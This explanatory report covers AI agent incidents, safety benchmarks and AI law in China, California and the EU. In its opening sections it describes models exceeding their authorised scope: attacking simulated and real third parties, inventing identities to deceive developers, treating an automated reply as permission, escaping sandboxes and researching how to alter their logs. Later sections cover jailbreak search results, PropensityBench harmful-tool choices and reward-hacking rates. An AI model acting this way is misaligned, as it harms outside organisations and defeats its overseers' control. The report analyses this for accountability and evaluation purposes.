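AISI's results can't be compared with the honeypot results because the tasks and conditions differed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block this kind of behaviour. The 29.2% figure therefore measures what the model attempts without that layer, and is a poor guide to how often a customer would see a completed attack. In the simulation, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security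 reviews.

Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions, which may have been unclear, to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Few employers would accept that such a reply permits an attack on third parties. The older models never asked, so asking is an improvement if a person is there to refuse.

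Models may also recognise that they are being tested. They might then behave better because they expect to be graded, or worse because they conclude that nothing real is at stake. AISI considered this the main limitation of its results, though it thought Astra might attempt similar attacks outside a simulation.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which reasoned a lot about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. The models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Such tests may therefore be more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI adds that a test environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

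A model's skill matters as well as its restraint, because a more capable agent can do more damage on the rare occasions when it exceeds its authorised scope. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a well-protected simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no people were defending the network. The models had also been told to attack it, so the result measures their ability and not whether they respect limits.

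### Anthropic's incidents and delay

In late July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, during its own cybersecurity evaluations. A configuration mistake had left an outside company's testing environment connected to the internet, so the models could reach real systems without first breaking out of a sandbox, as OpenAI's agents had to.

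Even AISI, a government body whose job is to test models, had trouble containing them. In July, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. The targets were real, which avoids one weakness of a simulation, but a single challenge is too narrow a basis for ranking the two developers' models.

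In November Anthropic held back its newest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company feared the model was more likely to be misused or to take unauthorised actions, such as hacking, without matching safeguards. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

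Anthropic said it paused the general release until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and limited its employees' use of a model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. Anthropic can trust its staff much more than the public, so the limit on employees' use makes most sense as protection against the model's own conduct.

Reports differ on what the six weeks refer to. Johnson applies them to the release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, applies them to the initial training of new frontier models, and adds that Anthropic said it made that decision independently of any security incidents. In the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei confirms the pause in releases and the limits on staff, but does not mention six weeks for either. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic considers unauthorised actions a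 serious risk, but not that the July break-ins caused the delay.

### Whether software can break the law

Hugging Face reported the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If a human employee had done what the agents did, the police would probably have treated it as a crime. But hacking laws generally punish a person who knowingly or intentionally enters a computer without permission. A model is not legally a person, so a court can't convict it, and nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

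A serious intrusion may therefore have taken place without anyone committing the crime of hacking. An agent's written remark that its actions were unauthorised doesn't easily prove the crime, because a prosecutor would still have to show what a human knew. "Unauthorised" describes the agents' conduct better than "unlawful" does, because it depends only on whether the owner gave permission. "Unlawful" is more useful for describing what people did or failed to do before the agents acted, since a company can break a legal duty by being careless, without intending harm.

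### Who answers for an agent

The strongest case for blame in the Hugging Face break-in is against OpenAI, which trained the model, chose the test, reduced the safeguards and left its best monitors off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments, and failed to act on them. OpenAI can fairly say that nobody knew of some of the flaws the agents exploited. That helps to excuse the sandbox's failure, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI resumed the tests in July without the monitoring it already used elsewhere.

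California has sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and a court may find that some of the incidents were minor or that OpenAI took reasonable care.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one organisation trains the model and another runs it. AISI set the challenge in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets, but Anthropic had trained the model. The owner of a small firm whose bookkeeping agent misuses a password has even less control, since he can't inspect the model's training and may never have heard of reward hacking. But he can decide which accounts the agent may open. It seems fair to hold the developer responsible for tendencies it could have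 found and corrected, and the operator for access it did not need to give. If one of them were always liable, the other would have less reason to prevent harm, whether by fixing the model or by limiting the agent's access.

Any such division depends on knowing what happened, and METR's investigation had limits. Its investigators did not examine OpenAI's own inquiry or OpenAI's planned remedies. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, and said these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future.

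METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these investigations should establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. OpenAI has agreed to give METR and three other organisations access to internal models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo Research will assess whether the company's safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developer.

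## What safety tests count as a failure

Developers and outside testers often sum up a model's safety in one number, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. That number depends on which requests the testers choose and which answers they count as failures. A test made up mostly of requests for slurs and erotica and a test made up of questions about pathogens are both called safety tests, but the first measures content restriction and the second measures misuse prevention.

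### Twelve hazards in one test

AILuminate, one of the broadest public tests, comes from MLCommons, an engineering consortium whose members include large AI companies. For the 2025 edition, MLCommons (2025) graded models on their answers to 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. It did not give developers the prompts in advance or access to the model that judges the answers, which makes it harder to train a model for the test. The table sorts the 12 categories by the kind of harm.

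| Kind of harm | AILuminate categories |
|---|---|
| Speech and other content | Hate, sexual content, defamation, intellectual property |
| Help with crimes or intrusion against particular people | Violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, privacy |
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Indiscriminate weapons |
| Bad advice to the user | Suicide and self-harm, specialised advice (such as medical or legal) |

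The sorting is rough because some categories combine content with practical help. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), which compares several category lists, reproduces the definition of violence in NVIDIA's Aegis list. The definition covers content that helps someone plan violence, content that encourages it, and vivid descriptions of it, so a plan for a bombing and a bloody scene in a war novel count as the same kind of failure.

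Suppose a test with AILuminate's categories gives each of them equal weight, and two invented models get these percentages of safe answers.

| | Speech (4 categories) | Crime (5) | Weapons (1) | Advice (2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 95% |
| Model B | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

A government or a primary school could not choose between Model A and Model B from the average alone. Model A helps with 60% of the questions about mass-casualty weapons. Model B helps with none of them, but about one in seven of its answers on the speech topics is hateful, sexual, defamatory or a breach of copyright. A government worried about terrorism should much prefer B. A primary school might reasonably prefer A, since its pupils are far more likely to see an obscene answer than to build a weapon.

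Weapons were even less prominent in older tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five tests under six headings: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. It had no heading for weapons of mass destruction, which now take up much of developers' safety policies. The Stanford University project was a response to a lack of common measures. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but by March 2024 only 12 had been used to evaluate the leading models.

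The score also depends on how hard the tester tries to get a bad answer. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that all the language models it covered did much worse under deliberate attack, despite strong results on standard benchmarks. A model that scores well on plainly worded requests will therefore probably respond safely to ordinary users, but it may still fail when someone is determined to get a bad answer.

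### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, scores only severe misuse and leaves out speech. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. They used 360 dangerous requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

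Half of the requests state a harmful aim openly. The other half are technical questions that outside specialists reviewed to make sure they would be dangerous no matter who asked them. Someone who asks how to get a gun to shoot a crowd can drop the purpose and ask how to get a gun, so the researchers left out such questions. This makes the grading clearer, but it also means the leaderboard doesn't cover the ordinary-looking questions about weapons that OpenAI restricted for teenagers.

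An answer counts as a failure only if it complies with the request, stays on the subject and contains at least half of the dangerous details on a checklist. Harmless information doesn't count toward that half, so a safe completion is not a failure. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of publicly known techniques and 500 combinations that an experienced tester chose.

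| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The search also found no combination that broke Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When all 1,000 attempts fail, the leaderboard gives a minimum cost, because an untried combination might still work. If one combination in 1,000 could break a model, 1,000 random attempts would still miss it 37% of the time. Timm and colleagues put the cost of breaking the most expensive model at more than a hundred times that of the cheapest.

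A model's weak points can differ by domain. With the expert's combinations, the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. The improvement in biology is probably real, but the automated grading makes it hard to be sure. In a check of 600 answers against human judgments, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of true failures. In biology they missed 33%. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology question would score about 67% and not count as universal. The misses evidently aren't spread evenly, since the graders found ten on Grok 4.3, but the biology counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

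xAI's own figure of 1% or 2% for jailbroken chat requests to Grok 4.20 is compatible with FAR.AI's results, even apart from the difference between the models. A developer that tries a few jailbreaks and averages the results can get a low rate, while someone who tries a thousand needs only one that works well.

### What the minimal standard requires

The same document sets out the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed types reliably gets usable help in the five domains. The researchers recommend several independent defences, such as separate filters on requests, the model's reasoning and its answers. Other developers already use these defences in their products and have described them publicly, so a company that fails can't easily claim the task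 is technically impossible.

Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not guarantee that a model is secure. Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to a particular model as they go, which take more resources but work better against strong defences. It also leaves out jailbreaks that work for only a few questions, such as the one the UK's AI Security Institute found for Claude Fable 5 within hours. A model could meet the standard even if it wrote racist abuse on request or refused every question.

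The subtitle of FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the reason for judging developers against a common minimum: "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". If Claude refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try Grok. This reasoning is much stronger for weapons than for speech, because one chatbot making crude jokes doesn't defeat the purpose of another declining to. But it also applies to open-weight models, which the leaderboard did not test, and an attacker with some technical skill may find one of them even easier to misuse than Grok.

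### One bad answer or a reliable method

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based organisation, judged the industry much more harshly in October 2026. It tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist might make, and only two models provisionally passed, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Of the rest, 81 gave a complete answer and 51 gave useful advice. All 13 models whose safeguards had been removed failed.

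The low rate of useful answers in some conditions suggests that the organisation failed a model for giving even one. With 627 requests, that is a very strict test, because a model with a 1 in 200 chance of giving a useful answer to each request would have a 96% chance of failing. An attack that succeeded so rarely would be far from universal on FAR.AI's measure.

The better measure depends on how much help an attacker needs. A single answer may be enough for a simple attack, such as one with a vehicle. Anthropic built its weapons filters on the assumption that a novice would need dozens of answers, and in that case a reliable way to get them is the greater danger. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments and companies to support its tests, which gives it some interest in an alarming headline. But it also wants them to support other groups' independent tests and to publish which models do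 well, not just which ones fail.

### From a requirement to an estimate of risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm would follow, which neither a failure rate nor a price in dollars can establish. In the five-step method of the UK's AI Security Institute, the developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, and against which attackers. It then lists its safeguards against people on the system, its safeguards for keeping attackers off the system, and its means of keeping both effective. It gathers evidence, for example from attacks by experts and from fixed sets of questions, and asks outsiders to run some of the tests or check the results. It plans regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explains why.

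*Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Security Institute wrote the paper with Redwood Research, MIT and the research programme MATS. In the example, a hypothetical developer has experts attack its safeguards to estimate how much effort an attacker would need. The developer can test parts of the safeguards separately and combine the results. It then enters the estimate into an *uplift model*, along with results from tests of the AI system's dangerous abilities and assumptions about who would attack.

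To illustrate such a calculation with invented figures, suppose 1,000 people a year would seriously try to use an AI system for an attack. One would succeed without the system and three would succeed with its full help, so an unprotected system would add two attacks a year. Experts find that getting past the safeguards takes 50 hours of skilled work, and the developer estimates that 95% of attackers would give up before then. The remaining 50 people would add 0.1 attacks a year, or one per decade.

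If somebody publishes a jailbreak that takes an hour to learn, and only 20% of attackers give up, the added risk rises to 1.6 attacks a year. The institute therefore wants developers to keep measuring the risk after release, for instance through a bounty programme for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, it wants them to improve the safeguards or change how they offer the model.

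This method helps by letting critics see which number to dispute. Experts can measure the 50 hours fairly well, but no safeguard test measures how many real attackers 50 hours would discourage. The uplift is also hard to estimate. In the 2025 laboratory trial of novices, the plausible range ran from a slight reduction in success to more than a doubling. A total can look precise even when it relies on guesses this uncertain, but a developer that releases a model without the calculation is making the same guesses without writing them down.

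A developer doesn't need an uplift model for hateful or obscene text, because it wants to prevent the text itself. Testers can count the bad answers, and a score like AILuminate's is better suited to that purpose.

### The same model in a chat and at work

FAR.AI sent its requests as chat messages and gave the models no tools, so its results don't apply directly to agents. The UK institute helped create AgentHarm, an early test of whether agents would do harm. AgentHarm found in 2024 that leading models carried out many of its 110 plainly malicious tasks even without a jailbreak. Those models are long out of date, but developers still use the test. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of its tasks, compared with almost none of xAI's harmful chat requests. The tasks and the chat requests were different, so the tools may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is too large to treat the chat result as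 evidence of how the agent will behave.

*Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, a newer test that has no malicious user. Scale, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, built it with the University of Maryland and others. An agent gets a task and a choice of tools, but the safe tool keeps failing, while a harmful one would work. The 5,874 tasks concern biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and *self-proliferation*, such as an agent copying itself to other computers.

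On average, models chose the harmful tool in 18.6% of cases without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate without pressure, at 2.2%, and its rate rose to 10.5% under the maximum pressure. When the researchers also gave the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name, o3's rate was 40.3%, even though they told the models what the tool would do. Renaming the tool had a similar effect on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, whose rate rose from 12.2% to 47.1%.

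Sehwag and Siegel conclude that many models avoid alarming keywords instead of considering the consequences. That is the most natural reading, although an agent might also take a tool's harmless name as a sign that the people who supplied it approve of its use. The test is also deliberately harsh, since a real agent could often stop and ask for help. But the situation is plausible, because the Hugging Face break-in began with agents that kept working on apparently impossible tasks.

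Chat models respond to surface cues too. According to The National, users who told the models they were terrorists planning an atrocity got a usable answer in just under 2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for users who said they were safety researchers. Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, said of a model that behaves this way, "It has been made polite." He has a point, because anyone can claim to be a safety researcher. Developers have good reasons to help real researchers, and trusted access lets them check the claim first.

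Refusals learned from chat therefore carry over poorly to agents. A harmful chat request is usually a sentence, often with a stated purpose or a word that signals harm, but an agent's harmful step may contain no such clue, so developers have to train and test agents separately. The models in PropensityBench are now more than a year old, and some newer ones do far better on related tests, so the weakness is not permanent.

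### Tests of excessive refusal

A model can get a perfect score on any list of harmful requests by refusing everything. To catch this, researchers have written harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. XSTest, one of the five tests in *HELM Safety*, includes such questions, as does the later OR-Bench. Refusing them counts as a failure, whereas a refusal in AILuminate usually counts as a success.

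Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures both kinds of mistake. The company, which compares AI models, combined a version of OR-Bench with three other public tests and one of its own that uses common jailbreak techniques. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the first.

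Even a balanced score can hide the difference between an overcautious model and a lax one. Suppose a score gives refusing harmful requests twice the weight of answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, the same as a model that refuses 90% and answers 88%. The second model would let through ten times as many harmful requests as the first, but the first would refuse two and a half times as many harmless ones. Because real users send far more harmless requests than harmful ones, as in the calculation for Anthropic's weapons filters, the overcautious model would probably affect far more people than you would expect from its score.

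The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and most privacy questions, where the answer depends on context. This makes the score easier to defend, but it excludes the cases where excessive refusal is hardest to judge, such as a penetration tester's request for an exploit.

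Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, including any built-in filters, and runs open-weight models without filters. This fairly represents how a motivated attacker would use an open-weight model, since they would not install a filter on a private computer. A hospital that runs an open-weight model behind its own filter may find it safer than its score indicates.

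NVIDIA and Microsoft developed the list of risks behind the index, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Both companies release AI models, so they have an interest in what the list includes.

### Separate scores

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that reports safety results by risk area rather than as one number. It has 17 benchmarks in nine areas. Four are catastrophic risks: chemical misuse, biological misuse, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other five are security, data protection, harmful content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. A reader can therefore look up a model's record on weapons separately from its record on hateful text. The company keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

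| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These three models rank in the same order in every column, but they differ much more on reward hacking, which here means cheating on ordinary tasks. The range is wider still across all the models in that test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that wants an agent to do its accounts should care more about this column than the two on weapons.

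The tracker gives the chance of breaking the weapons safeguards in one attempt, but measures prompt injection by whether any of 15 attacks succeeds. If attempts were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% for chemical weapons would become about 19% over 15 attempts. iAfrica reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. A break on one question is a much smaller failure than a universal jailbreak, so the figure doesn't contradict FAR.AI's finding that an earlier OpenAI model resisted all 1,500 of its combinations.

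Separate tests can also mix restricting content and preventing dangerous or unlawful actions in one score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two tests that Gray Swan ran on one developer's model. The first covers cyber attacks, with 54 malicious scenarios and 46 dual-use ones. A model that declines all 46 dual-use scenarios may be safe or may be useless to defenders. The second, called "Content Harm", has 50 scenarios that range from violent crime, fraud and arson to discrimination, copyright and political disinformation, so helping with arson could lower the score as much as writing a defamatory article.

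Developers run most of the safety tests with public results, so an outside tracker is useful, but outsiders can have ties to developers too. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the independence of the testers. Gray Swan tests models for developers, though it says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with NVIDIA. The partnership has not obviously helped NVIDIA's results. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model in the prompt-injection test, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time.

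## What Chinese, Californian and European law require

Unlike a public tracker such as Gray Swan's, the law is binding on developers where they do business. China's AI safety rules mainly cover chatbot output, California's cover the risk of catastrophes, and the European Union's cover both.

### China's question banks

China regulates chatbots directly through the 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services. A set of security requirements makes these measures more specific and practical, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explained when the requirements were still a draft. The final version is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is aimed mainly at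 services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The word *ānquán* in its Chinese title can mean either "safety" or "security".

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation or health |
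| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, unauthorised use of someone's likeness |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance |

Many of these would fit an American company's usage policy, which might also forbid ethnic hatred or defamation. The rules on political risks are different because they protect the state. A ban on harming the national image could cover much ordinary journalism. The 31 risks don't explicitly include chemical or biological weapons or cyber attacks, although a regulator could presumably treat help with them as a danger to national security.

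To test a model, the developer builds three banks of questions and updates them at least monthly. The first has at least 2,000 questions on all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the risks. The second bank has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. The third has at least 500 that it must not refuse. Testers draw at least 300 from each of these two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the second bank and may refuse no more than 5% of those drawn from the third.

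With 300 questions from each bank, the model may therefore wrongly answer up to 15 and wrongly refuse up to 15. Because the limits are separate, a model that refuses too many permitted questions fails even if it refuses every forbidden one. If the two scores were averaged, it could pass.

The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refuses all questions about the government would probably fail. But its answers must not harm the national image, so the safest way to pass is to give an officially acceptable account. Western tests of excessive refusal are meant to protect users' access to information. The Chinese test also does this for harmless questions, but on political ones it may mainly ensure that users hear the approved view.

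The standard also covers training data. Developers must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". This could affect foreign users of an open-weight Chinese model, who can remove its filters but can't easily teach it what its training data left out. For the public service, developers also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

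The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports the official registration and testing of AI services. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's text. CSET thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

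### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature called the bill "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency.

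The State of California's SB 53 (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
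- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The first item concerns misuse, while the other two mostly concern a model's own conduct. The second covers conduct that would be a crime if a person had done it, which avoids the question of whether software can commit a crime.

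California's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using their models internally. With each new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses, any restrictions, the results of their risk assessments and the role of outside assessors. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

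SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework but sets no level of safety that a model must meet. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promises to block 95% of dangerous requests can therefore break the law by blocking only 90%. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to take "appropriate" measures. SB 53 did not require xAI to keep its limit of one answered question in 20, which the company removed from its framework in June 2026. However, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

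SB 53 doesn't cover offensive speech, pornography, political bias or defamation. It also doesn't cover serious harm on a smaller scale, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where the nine deaths were far below the threshold. Information that is publicly available in a similar form outside AI models doesn't count towards a catastrophic risk, and neither do lawful activities of the federal government. The law therefore wouldn't have helped Anthropic keep Claude out of lawful surveillance or autonomous weapons.

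Even the Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable. It was a cyberattack by AI agents, but no injuries or damage near $1 billion were reported. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found that the agents had researched ways to alter their records, so this clause arguably applied. If it did, OpenAI had 15 days to report the incident.

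### The First Amendment

California could not simply have copied China's list, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution generally prevents the government from restricting speech because of its content. The exceptions are narrow categories such as incitement, true threats, defamation, obscenity and child sexual abuse material, and do not include hate speech. Courts allow other restrictions on content only if the government proves that they serve a compelling purpose and go no further than necessary. The law is less settled on how far a chatbot's answers count as protected speech, but a ban on offensive answers would also affect what users may read and what companies may publish. Reporting requirements can also be unconstitutional. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make large social networks report how they define and handle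 hate speech. SB 53's reporting requirements are easier to defend because they concern the risk of mass death or enormous damage, not a company's opinions about speech.

American developers therefore write most of their own rules on offensive content, which is why Claude and Grok can differ so much. The federal "woke AI" order didn't change this, because it applied only to what the government buys. The content rules usually appear in a usage policy or a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, while the measures that California can enforce are in the safety frameworks. When an American company calls both "safeguards", the word covers content rules that are a commercial choice and safety measures that are increasingly a legal duty.

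### The EU's systemic risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks that come from the abilities of such models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four systemic risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess:

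- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also consider a much wider set of possible risks, including hateful, violent, false or illegal content, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They must also consider risks to freedom of expression, so a developer should check whether its own filters restrict what people can say.

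A developer has to treat these content risks as systemic only if they are specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. A single racist joke clearly fails this test. A company could argue that fake nudes fail it too because older programs could already make them, though Grok's output in January 2026 was certainly large enough to meet the condition on scale. xAI agreed to the safety chapter five months before those images appeared. The main risks in xAI's current framework are only the four that the Code always requires.

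The EU regulates most harmful content through other rules, such as the Digital Services Act and the ban on AI-made intimate images. Since August 2026, it has also required chatbots to disclose that they are automated and deepfakes to carry a label.

### What signatories must do

Signatories first write a framework that divides each of the four risks into measurable tiers. They test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If it isn't, they cannot go ahead until they have reduced it. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer has to stop only if its own framework requires it.

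The Code requires safety measures that can withstand jailbreaks and attempts to remove them through further training. Its examples include filtering training data, monitoring requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and releasing it first to vetted users. Developers use nearly the same measures to restrict content. The Code doesn't prescribe any one of them, which is sensible because an open-weight model needs different protection from one that runs only on its developer's servers.

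Signatories must also protect the weights from theft, including by insiders, and give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the released model. This access includes the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. The evaluators can then measure both what the model could do and how much the safeguards prevent, which customers can't do by testing the public version.

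If a model contributes to a serious incident, the developer must report it to the Commission's AI Office. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These rules cover many incidents that California's leave out, since even a single death must be reported.

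The developer still decides what risk is acceptable, but it has to justify the decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. Unlike readers of a public framework, who can only object, the AI Office can question the developer about the decision.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). Google signed the whole code but expressed concern about the effect of the EU's AI rules on innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

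Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers that don't follow the Code must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

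### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict access to a model, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU has postponed a separate set of rules for AI systems in high-risk uses until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

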